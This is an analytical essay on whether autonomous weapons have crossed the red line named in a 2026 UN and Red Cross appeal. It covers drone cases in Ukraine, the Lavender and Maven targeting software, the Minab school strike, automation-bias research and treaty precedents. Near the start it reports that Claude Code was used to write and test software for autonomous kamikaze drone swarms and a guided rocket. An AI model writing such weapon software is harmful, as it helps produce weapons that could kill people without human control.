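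In one of the Russian cases, freelancers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and test software for a swarm of kamikaze drones. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reports that the freelancers wanted the swarm to be fully autonomous. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* adds that the drones were to select targets and detonate without a human in the loop. The news site DroneXL (2026) reports that the targets included people and that no human could veto an attack.

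None of these reports connects the freelancers to the attack in Zaporizhzhia. Anthropic's reporting period includes the months when Russia was testing its Molniyas there, so the dates don't rule out a link. But The Insider describes the freelancers' drones as FPVs, small drones that a pilot normally flies using video goggles, and the Molniya is a different type of aircraft. The group of about six Molniyas doesn't suggest a link either, since drones can fly together without coordinating as a swarm.

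Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, said in an interview in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that within a year the company's models had become much better at tasks such as optimising a drone or the software on a missile. Developers also did not need its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. All the weapons cases involved only the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

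Help with programming is far from enough to produce a working weapon. The group in Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software, then test-fired a guided rocket, but the test apparently failed. The Russian freelancers were trying to build a weapon that would target people by itself, which the Zaporizhzhia drone is not known to have done. The reports describe no attack using the freelancers' software.

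## Gaza and Iran: software that proposes targets and people who approve them

Journalists' first example of machines choosing whom to kill is often software that does not itself fire weapons. Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, wrote that AI is "already picking targets and killing people", and listed Israel's software in Gaza before Russia's drones in Ukraine. Common Dreams, reporting on the August appeal, wrote that the United States and Israel use AI "to make targeting decisions".

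Soldiers in both armies have to approve what the software proposes, so the argument depends on how carefully they did so.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from one article, *‘Lavender’*, which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) wrote for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. He spoke to six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and had, according to Progressive Hub, personally used AI to generate targets.

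Lavender proposes people as targets, and another Israeli system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings that militants may be using. According to an earlier +972 report cited by The Conversation, the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically". A third system, Where's Daddy?, monitors the people Lavender has marked and alerts the army when they return home, often to their families.

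According to Abraham, engineers gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned what they had in common, such as changing phones often or belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant. It then gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how closely they fitted the pattern. Officers chose the score above which a person counted as a suspected militant.

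*‘Lavender’* reports that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians at its peak. One officer told Abraham that the number kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold. The software assigned the scores, but people decided what score was high enough to put someone on a list for bombing.

About two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the software had marked someone. Before that, intelligence staff had checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that about 90 percent belonged to Hamas members, which is where the reported 10 percent error rate comes from. If that rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 were wrongly marked. According to Abraham's sources, the mistakes included people with the same name as a militant and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

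Longreads (2024) reproduces the passage critics cite most, in which one source said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. The check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man marked because he shared a militant's name or had his old phone.

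Abraham's sources also said the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a single junior militant. Lavender didn't set that number. Many of the people who died in such strikes would have died even if every name on the list had been correct.

The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. Anonymous officers admitted that nobody vetted the lists thoroughly, but Gault's article obscures the dispute by attributing this admission to the Israel Defense Forces.

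Later reporting has undermined part of the denial. A week after Abraham's article, The Guardian described a recording of a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He said the unit had used machine learning to find unknown Hamas members during the fighting in Gaza in 2021. But he also said that people made the decisions, as the army maintains. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order from the first day of the war had let officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in each strike, close to what Abraham's sources had said.

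The figures of 20 seconds and 10 percent are less certain. The Guardian also published the officers' accounts in April 2024, but Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared them with the newspaper, so the two reports are not independent. Accounts from six people with direct experience are better evidence than the single second-hand account of the Bakhmut test, but they cover the first weeks and may not apply to every unit or the rest of the war.

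### Maven in the war on Iran

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000.

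Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said commanders used to need eight or nine systems for this work. Now they can identify a target, choose a weapon and order a unit to strike by clicking on a screen. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) divides Maven's work into generating targets, matching them with munitions and assessing the damage afterwards.

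Before the war, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The Decoder, citing The Guardian, reports that the system also recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to assess whether a strike is legal. If so, the software now contributes to the legal review, which should be one of the checks on its proposals.

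Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven, but accounts of its role differ. The Decoder wrote that Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That figure may be the number of targets American forces struck rather than the number software proposed, since the Post reported that the whole system had suggested hundreds. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest. Defense One described Claude as something like a sophisticated interface to Maven's other parts, most of which are older.

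That March, Defense One reported that Pentagon policy still required humans to select all targets. Legal advisers review each proposed target, and a three-star commander usually approves it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), said that AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

### The school in Minab

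On the first morning of the war, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Early Iranian counts were higher, up to 175.

The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. By 2016 a wall separated it from the base, and it had its own entrances. American target records still listed the site as military. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main target database.

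In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed "human error in wartime". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* took the same view. In July, Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cited CNN's sources as saying that senior commanders, for the sake of "expediency", had bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. The alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

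By September, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review were also blaming AI. They told Bloomberg that Maven's recommended sites for the first day had included the school, and that some CENTCOM staff had trusted its recommendations too much. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings, but its headline goes further than they do. The investigators also blamed outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Some personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence on Minab, but it did not.

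The claims that commanders ignored warnings and that staff waited for a warning that never came could both be true if the alerts sat in the target database and Maven did not pass them on, or if different people saw different screens. Only the Pentagon's findings could settle this.

On either account, the mistake began with a record made by people. A former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site hadn't already been on a target list. Maven seems to have ranked the old error among the day's priorities, and the people who received the ranking seem to have taken it as a sign that someone had checked.

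Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir and Anthropic both declined to comment to the Post in March. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

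The day before the war began, the Pentagon moved to cut ties with Anthropic, partly because the company would not let it use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) explains that by this Anthropic meant weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. The refusal therefore did not cover Maven, in which a person approves each target.

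The Pentagon has not published its findings. Investigators gave CENTCOM a first version in April. In a July letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), senators demanded the full investigation and an unclassified version by 20 July. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections of 3 November. It was still unreleased more than three weeks after the vote, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. President Trump has said "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

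### How people treat a machine's advice

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the habit of following a machine's recommendation without checking it. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Gault that people trust systems more when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, which is "exactly the situation in which soldiers are in".

*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that came close to the situation that worries Gisel. Participants briefly saw a series of aerial images with symbols marking enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol, identified it as enemy or civilian, heard a robot's opinion and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. When it disagreed with them, participants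 changed their minds in about two thirds of cases. Their first answers were right about 70 percent of the time, but their final answers were right only about half the time.

That is a large effect, but the participants had no military training, and the experiment was designed to leave them uncertain about what they had seen. An analyst with a good photograph and an hour to study it has more reason to trust her own judgment.

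People sometimes defer to software even when they have good evidence against it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who faced the same problems without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted it. CENTCOM's staff may have made the first kind of mistake at Minab, by assuming that nothing was wrong because Maven hadn't flagged a problem.

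Training may help, though a little knowledge can make people more likely to defer to AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most likely to defer, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. An army that gives thousands of officers a short course on a new system could leave many of them in the group most likely to defer.

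Deferring to the machine is reasonable when it is more accurate than the person, which it isn't always. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. The system may have improved since, and the error at Minab came from an old record rather than a misread image.

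### How much time a strike rate leaves

Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small". Reviewing 1,000 targets one at a time over 24 hours would leave about 86 seconds for each. Ten people sharing the work on 12-hour shifts would have 7,200 minutes between them, or about seven minutes per target.

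The table gives the result for other numbers of staff and for 342 targets a day, the average for 13,000 targets in 38 days. The calculation is based on the assumption that one person reviews each target and that everyone works 12 hours, all of them spent on reviews.

| Reviewers | 1,000 targets a day | 342 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 7 minutes | 21 minutes |
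| 50 | 36 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 100 | 1 hour 12 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes |

If two people, such as an analyst and a lawyer, have to examine every target, the times halve. The first two rows correspond to a staffing cut that senators described in another letter on the U.S. Senate website. They wrote that the Pentagon had reduced CENTCOM's civilian harm team from ten people to one full-time member before the war. According to Bloomberg's sources, no civilian harm specialist looked at the Minab site before the strike.

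But an army can review its targets long before it strikes them. The United States had been planning for a possible war with Iran for decades, and the Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites for this one. Ten reviewers working 12 hours a day for the four weeks before the war could have spent more than three hours on each of the first 1,000 targets. A high strike rate is therefore weak evidence of careless approval when most of the list is old. New targets strengthen that evidence, and planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack.

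Old targets need checking too, because buildings change use. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have had an updated review. In this case, seven minutes would probably have been enough if someone had been assigned to check. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and Semafor's article argues that an internet search could have prevented the disaster.

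### The person who can refuse

Defenders of these systems can accept most of this and still deny that a machine selects the targets. Neither Lavender nor Maven can attack anything until a person approves, and that person can say no. If the approval is reckless, the person who gave it and the commanders who set the rules are answerable for it. In October, retired US General David Petraeus said of Minab that he believed a human had made the final decision. Bloomberg's reporting supports him, since it describes Maven as informing a human decision, not ordering the attack.

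This correctly reads the definition of an autonomous weapon, because even a careless approval is a human intervention. If carelessness were enough to turn targeting software into an autonomous weapon, the same program would be one when a tired officer was on duty and stop being one when a diligent officer took over. States could hardly write a treaty around that distinction, and inspectors could not enforce it.

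The reply also places blame on people, where much of it belongs. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders before Minab bypassed automatic warnings rather than deferring to a machine. In Gaza, people set the score at which a man became a target, allowed officers to skip the evidence and decided how many of his neighbours could die with him. Saying that an algorithm chose the dead understates the responsibility of the people who made those decisions.

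However, the authority to refuse is a weak safeguard unless an officer can see the evidence, has time to consider it and can say no without trouble from superiors. Abraham's sources describe officers who had that authority but little chance to discover why they should use it. Speeding up approval was part of the idea from the beginning. In a 2021 book published under a pen name, the commander of Unit 8200 wrote that machines could remove the "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

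Armies could show whether human approval is a meaningful check by publishing how often officers reject the software's proposals. Neither army has published this figure. Suppose that one proposal in ten is wrong, as in the Lavender sample, and that officers reject one in a hundred. Even if every rejection is correct, officers would still approve nine tenths of the wrong proposals. A low rejection rate would be reassuring only if an independent check showed that the proposals were nearly always right.

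The other half of the reply, that someone is answerable, has some experimental support. In a follow-up study, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who expected to have to justify their performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds. But this works only if people expect to be questioned. Nine months after Minab, the Pentagon had not said publicly who approved the school as a target. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, so someone may be legally answerable, but an officer approving targets today has little reason to expect an investigation whose findings will be made public.

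Lavender is the harder case for defenders of nominal approval. Maven recommended a building that American records wrongly listed as military, and the children died because they were inside. Lavender marked individual men, and according to the sources, officers checked only each man's sex. The officer's approval still caused the strike, but it is hard to say that the officer chose this man over any other, since the software supplied the name and nobody had looked at the reasons.

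Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a person or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the decision afterwards. He said militaries rarely get AI tools that help prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. It might have flagged the school, although commanders who bypassed the earlier warnings could also bypass its warnings.

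## Whether the cases meet the appeal's own wording

On 25 August 2026, the day of the appeal, news agencies reported that nobody had confirmed an attack of the kind it warned about. Larson (2026) wrote for AFP, in *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, that experts knew of "no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to directly target humans". Reuters reported much the same, and the UN's Geneva office referred to unconfirmed reports. But Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told reporters that day that armies were already using autonomous weapons on the battlefield.

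Both statements can be true, because armies can use autonomous weapons without aiming them at people. Reuters made both points in one sentence. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper, counts some loitering munitions and the systems that protect vehicles from incoming rockets among the autonomous weapons already in use. It says that armies generally use them only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. The paper makes an exception for mines, which armies have used much more freely.

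The Associated Press's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Gisel. It reported that the UN and the Red Cross "haven't confirmed use on the battlefield", although Gisel had just confirmed it. The Associated Press had introduced the weapons as "killer robots", so it may have meant only those that kill people.

AFP's sentence is narrower than it looks. "Confirmed" excludes Libya and the Bakhmut test, "fully autonomous" excludes terminal guidance, "weapons" excludes Lavender and Maven, and "directly" excludes the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia. AFP doesn't name its experts, so it's unclear whether they considered these cases or didn't know of them.

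"No confirmed use" is also a weaker claim than "dangerously close". The experts were describing what anyone could prove, while Guterres and Spoljaric implied that no machine had yet crossed the line. A drone without a data link may leave no record of what it selected, so armies could be using such drones regularly before anyone confirms an attack. The evidence available that August justified saying only that nobody knew whether a machine had crossed the line.

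### Four readings of the line

People who disagree about whether the line has been crossed often define it differently. On the loosest reading, armies cross it by using any autonomous weapon. They did that decades ago, as the ICRC acknowledges in its answers to common questions. The claim is true on this reading, but nobody involved in the appeal denies it.

Another reading is that the line is crossed when a machine selects a target and someone dies as a result, whatever the target was. A drone that picks out a tank and kills the crew would count, as would one that picks out a fuel tank and kills a passer-by. But so would the decades-old Harpy, if it dived on a radar and killed the soldiers operating it.

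A stricter reading requires the machine to have selected people as its targets. This reading is closest to the appeal's phrase "targeting of humans" and to the ban the ICRC wants on autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons". *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by the disarmament group Article 36, had already argued for prohibiting such targeting. It noted that the Geneva talks were officially about "lethal" autonomous weapons, which had led people to ask whether states meant only weapons aimed at people.

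Finally, crossing the line could mean that selecting people by machine has become a routine and accepted practice among armies, carried out without penalty. Parts of the appeal support this reading. It says that "we" are close to crossing, which fits the world as a whole better than one Ukrainian unit, and it expresses concern about weapons that have "proliferated beyond control". If this is what Guterres and Spoljaric meant, one secret test could not cross the line.

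The appeal defines the line as an act, the autonomous targeting of humans, which favours the reading about people as targets. A single instance of that act would cross the line. But no official definition settles the matter. UN News reported in June 2025 that, after 11 years of talks, states still did not agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

### The five cases compared

The table applies each reading to the five cases. "If true" means the answer depends on whether the account of the attack is correct.

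| Case | Autonomous weapon in use? | Machine's selection led to deaths? | Machine selected people as targets? | Accepted practice? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Possibly | Not shown | Not shown | No | Weak: an ambiguous passage in a UN report, which the maker disputes |
| Terminal guidance in Ukraine | No, a pilot selects the target | No | No | Terminal guidance is, but machine selection is not | Good: crews and makers describe how it works |
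| Bakhmut test, 2024 | Yes, if true | Yes, if true | Probably, if true | No, a single test | Weak: one second-hand account |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Probably | Possibly | No | No | Moderate: wreckage, but the descriptions of the code come from Ukraine |
| Targeting software in Gaza and Iran | No, it applies no force | Only if a proposal counts as a selection | Arguably for Lavender, no for the school in Minab | Machine proposals are, but people must approve them | Good on its use, weaker on how carefully people checked |

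Of the weapons, only the Bakhmut drones come close to meeting the appeal's wording, and the evidence for that attack is among the weakest. The best-documented weapons, the drones with terminal guidance, clearly don't meet it. Evidence is weaker for attacks closer to the red line partly because it is less likely that anyone saw the machine select the target. A pilot who marks a truck on a screen can tell a reporter about it afterwards, but nobody watches a drone without a video link choose its target.

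Lavender is different because several officers described how it was used, and it did pick out people. It is not an autonomous weapon, but the appeal's red line includes the word "targeting", so a critic who thinks a 20-second check doesn't count as a decision could argue that Israel crossed the line in Gaza. The critic would still have to explain why targeting that needed an officer's approval was "autonomous".

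Kateryna Bondar thinks the Russian V2U drone has probably chosen its own targets in combat. This case strengthens the claim that armies use autonomous weapons to attack, but it would meet the appeal's wording only if the drone's software searched for people, which nobody has shown.

### Commentators who disagree about the same drone

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz counts both the Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia cases as killings by autonomous machines. He writes that the Bakhmut drones killed humans "probably for the first time", and his only doubt is whether this attack was the first. If he is right, a machine has crossed the line as the appeal words it.

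He writes that the operators in the Zaporizhzhia case "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true if the Ukrainian account is correct, but it doesn't follow that the machine picked out the three people who died, since its software was apparently looking for propane tanks.

This matters less to Castellanos-Jankiewicz than it would to Guterres and Spoljaric, because he is mainly asking who can be held responsible. The Asser Institute (2026), the research centre where he works, describes his subject as the gap in legal enforcement when human control is absent. He points out that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. A commander whose drone unforeseeably kills someone while nobody is watching is therefore unlikely to face prosecution, whether the drone was searching for people or fuel tanks.

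The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, told Jacobin that it wasn't clear to him that the Zaporizhzhia drone was fully autonomous. People had chosen to attack gas cylinders, chosen the service station and launched the drone toward it, and he saw "not an enormous amount of choice" left for the machine. He compared the drone to Ukrainian ones that chase a person or tank someone has designated.

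Sparrow added that weapons had been able to do this for a long time. His examples were the Harpy and an American anti-ship missile that crews fire toward a group of enemy ships. The missile picks the most valuable ship by itself, and if another missile has already destroyed that one, it targets the next. Three things seemed new to him in Zaporizhzhia: Russia had used such a drone, the drone contained a widely available chip, and it killed civilians.

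Castellanos-Jankiewicz and Sparrow agree on what the operators did but disagree about whether choosing a type of target and a place is enough human choice. The ICRC's definition supports Castellanos-Jankiewicz. The Ukrainian drones in Sparrow's comparison follow a target that someone has already picked, which the Russian drone apparently did not. Sparrow's two older examples do choose their targets after launch, but they show only that autonomous weapons are not new, which doesn't rule out the Russian drone being one.

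Sparrow's argument is stronger under a more demanding definition of "fully autonomous". He notes that some people reserve the term for the kind of agency that recent AI systems show. None of the drones in these cases, including the ones near Bakhmut, would meet that definition.

Other writers are less careful about which line they mean. A column in The Gazette cites New Scientist's report on the Bakhmut test as evidence that "we've already crossed that line", meaning the line at which an autonomous weapon takes a life. Ruberry's headline the day before the appeal called the Zaporizhzhia drone "fully autonomous", a description Sparrow doubts. The introduction to Matthew Rosenquist's article in Help Net Security says the drone's AI "picked its own target". But Rosenquist calls for rules before such deaths "become normalized", so on his view a machine can have killed people without the world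 having accepted it.

Some of the strongest opponents of these weapons have been the most cautious about saying that they are already in use. Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently asked questions*, an undated page from the campaign for a ban, says that there are "not yet verified reports" of weapons that choose a target and attack without human approval, and that states are deploying "precursor systems". Taken literally, the first statement would contradict even what the ICRC says about missile defences on warships, so the campaign presumably means weapons aimed at people. In March 2026, before the Bakhmut test became public, Human Rights Watch also wrote of a "slide toward" fully autonomous killing.

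By September both Ukrainian cases were public, but *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) still described full autonomy as yet to come. McAuliffe worried that battlefield incentives would "completely push aside human targeting", meaning that people would no longer choose the targets. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. Both warnings are about what becomes normal in war, so they could be right even if Castellanos-Jankiewicz is right about Bakhmut.

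### Whether landmines crossed the line first

The usual definitions of an autonomous weapon can also cover anti-personnel mines, so one could object that machines have been targeting humans for generations and that the appeal's warning comes far too late.

The ICRC accepts much of this comparison. *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an explanation by ICRC adviser Davison, says that mines "can be considered rudimentary autonomous weapons". Davison explains that with any autonomous weapon, the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user. The position paper lists weight among the things a weapon's sensors can measure, so a mine's target profile could be anything heavy enough to set it off. Campaigners made the comparison as early as 2012, when Matthew Bolton, Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes called both landmines and autonomous robots "killing by machine" in a statement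 for Article 36. Bobillier reproduces the statement in a case study for the ICRC's online casebook.

If mines are autonomous weapons, and armies laid some of them specifically for people to step on, then autonomous weapons have already targeted humans. Yet the ICRC's president signed a text that treats such targeting as still to come.

Under the ICRC's definition, matching a profile is enough to count as selecting a target, so a weapon doesn't have to search an area and choose among the things it finds. A drone can do that, whereas a mine stays where a soldier put it and can't tell a soldier from a farmer. This difference is probably what most people have in mind when they talk about machines choosing whom to kill, and it could be used to argue that a mine doesn't really select anything. But it would be odd to treat a weapon as less objectionable because it can tell fewer things apart.

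Some mines may be sophisticated enough to count as selecting targets. Sparrow notes that a modern anti-tank mine can distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle, and that some mines count passing vehicles so that the whole column is in the minefield before the first explosion. He finds it "hard to get too worried about that". The ICRC says that the rules on mines apply when a drone delivers a munition that meets the definition of a mine, and that in some circumstances this could also be an autonomous weapon.

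A better reply is that mines did cross a line and states eventually responded. They restricted mines in a CCW protocol in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996. In 1997 most states decided that this wasn't enough and banned mines designed to be triggered by a person. They left anti-vehicle mines legal, drawing much the same distinction between people and objects that the appeal relies on. Guterres and Spoljaric could have avoided the objection by saying that the world was close to crossing the line again, with weapons that can move and search.

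The mines objection doesn't help people who say the line was first crossed in Ukraine, either. If a mine is enough to cross it, the Bakhmut drones were not the first machines to do so.

### Whether a breach abolishes the rule

Even if Kokhanovskyy's account of Bakhmut is right in every detail, one could object that a moral line is a rule, and that breaking a rule doesn't abolish it, just as a theft doesn't repeal the law against stealing. The first joint appeal, in 2023, stated the line as a rule.

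This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the test made the appeal pointless. The demand for a ban would stand, and a confirmed breach would probably make it more urgent. But the statement that the world is "close to crossing" the line would still be out of date.

The ICRC has continued to state the rule since the two Ukrainian cases became public. In *ICRC president*, a statement to the UN Security Council on 24 November, Spoljaric (2026) said that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. On 3 December, the ICRC law and policy blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) again argued for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

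A rule can still weaken if enough people break it. The ICRC (2026) warns that without clear limits, "future practice risks eroding existing protections". In its position paper, it argues that the most successful bans came before armies had used the weapons. For example, states renounced exploding bullets in 1868 and, much later, blinding lasers. Every army could comply because none had come to rely on them. Anti-personnel mines have been harder to eliminate because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their potential adversaries do.

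States can also abandon a rule openly. Reuters mentioned that European countries had recently withdrawn from the mine ban treaty because of Russian threats. A government that withdraws tells other states that it no longer considers itself bound, unlike one that breaches the treaty in secret.

By that standard, machine selection of people is not yet accepted practice, because the governments in these cases have either denied it or not acknowledged it. They may have military reasons for secrecy, but their repeated denials suggest that they expect others to condemn it. Mykhailo Fedorov's statement about Ukraine's tests in Crimea comes closest to an open admission.

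### Whether it is the right line

Some people think machines should be allowed to select human targets if they do it better than soldiers. In a 2012 report excerpted by Bobillier, Human Rights Watch summarised one of their arguments, that robots do not feel the fear and rage that can lead soldiers to attack civilians, and can act without concern for their own survival. Human Rights Watch opposes the weapons but conceded that these observations "have some merit". If a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same battle, a ban would require armies to use the option more dangerous to civilians.

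On this view, the important line is an acceptable error rate. Semafor's *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* contrasts a weapon with a 99.9999 percent chance of hitting the intended target with one at 90 percent. In a million attacks, the first would miss about once and the second about 100,000 times. Someone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths could reasonably accept the first and reject the second.

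Human Rights Watch answered that emotions also restrain soldiers. A soldier might be legally entitled to shoot an armed child but hold fire out of compassion, while a robot might shoot. An engineer could reply that a machine can be programmed never to fire at children, and that no army can guarantee the same of its soldiers. Such programming would work only if the machine could reliably recognise a child in combat.

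The ICRC's position paper raises a similar difficulty with surrender. A soldier laying down a rifle and one about to aim it may look alike to a sensor, though only the second is a lawful target. This is a strong objection to the simple drones that armies can build cheaply. It is weaker as a permanent objection to autonomous weapons, because software is getting better at recognising what people are doing, and a frightened soldier can misread the same movement.

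None of the five cases tests whether machines could be more discriminating. The drones near Bakhmut were reportedly sent to kill everyone in an area, and the one in Zaporizhzhia was sent to a civilian petrol station. Supporters can fairly say they have different weapons in mind. Opponents can answer that armies have so far shown more interest in getting past jammers than in sparing civilians.

The Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* quotes a co-founder of Foundation, a company developing robot soldiers, who sees "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers". But a remotely operated robot would also keep soldiers out of danger, so this argument justifies letting the robot choose whom to kill only where a person cannot decide in time or has lost contact with it.

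Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, objected in 2013 that people who talk of "riskless war" seem to count only the lives of those who have the technology. He also wrote that most legal and moral codes assume that a human being makes the decision to take a life, an objection that more accurate weapons would not resolve.

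## What the claim changed in the treaty talks

The claim that autonomous weapons have already crossed the red line makes a treaty look more urgent and also harder to get. If a machine has already picked out and killed people, diplomats have evidence of harm, but at least one army would have to give up a working weapon. If none has, a ban would require armies to give up something they don't yet rely on, but nobody can point to victims, and opponents can call the ban premature.

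### Blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines

The ICRC's case for acting early relies partly on the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in October 1995. A few armies were developing such weapons at the time, and a Chinese manufacturer was advertising one, but no army had used them widely. Supporters of the ban relied on doctors, who could explain how a laser damages the retina and that the damage cannot be repaired, because there were not yet large numbers of blinded soldiers to cite as evidence.

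The protocol also required armies to give up little. It bans only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so armies kept their laser range-finders and bomb-guiding lasers, although these can blind someone by accident. Even so, the Pentagon accepted a ban only weeks before the conference.

Mines were different because armies had laid them for decades. By the mid-1990s the ICRC estimated that they killed or injured about 2,000 people a month, and its surgeons were treating many of the survivors. When the CCW talks produced only tighter restrictions, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW. In December 1997, 122 states signed the resulting treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not join. Many of the signatories had used mines, and they had to destroy their stocks within four years of the treaty taking effect for them.

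| | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Anti-personnel autonomous weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of harm | Medical predictions | Thousands of casualties a year | One unconfirmed test |
| Willing states | All CCW members, including the main military powers | 122 signatories, without the United States, Russia or China | About 100 want a binding treaty or are open to one, but Russia and the United States oppose it |
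| What armies had to give up | A weapon that few possessed | Existing stocks and a cheap way to defend ground | Mostly a future option, unless some are using it in secret |

On the evidence so far, the laser precedent fits better. Even if Kokhanovskyy's account of the Bakhmut test is right, ten drones on one day is a tiny deployment compared with the millions of mines in the ground by 1997. Nobody has shown that an army depends on machines to select people.

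In two respects, though, these weapons are more like mines. They are cheap, and many groups can get them. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) quotes Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, as saying that autonomous weapons are "easy to purchase or even to create", including for criminal groups. They also meet a current military need. Ukraine is short of soldiers and faces heavy jamming, whereas no army in 1995 urgently needed blinding lasers.

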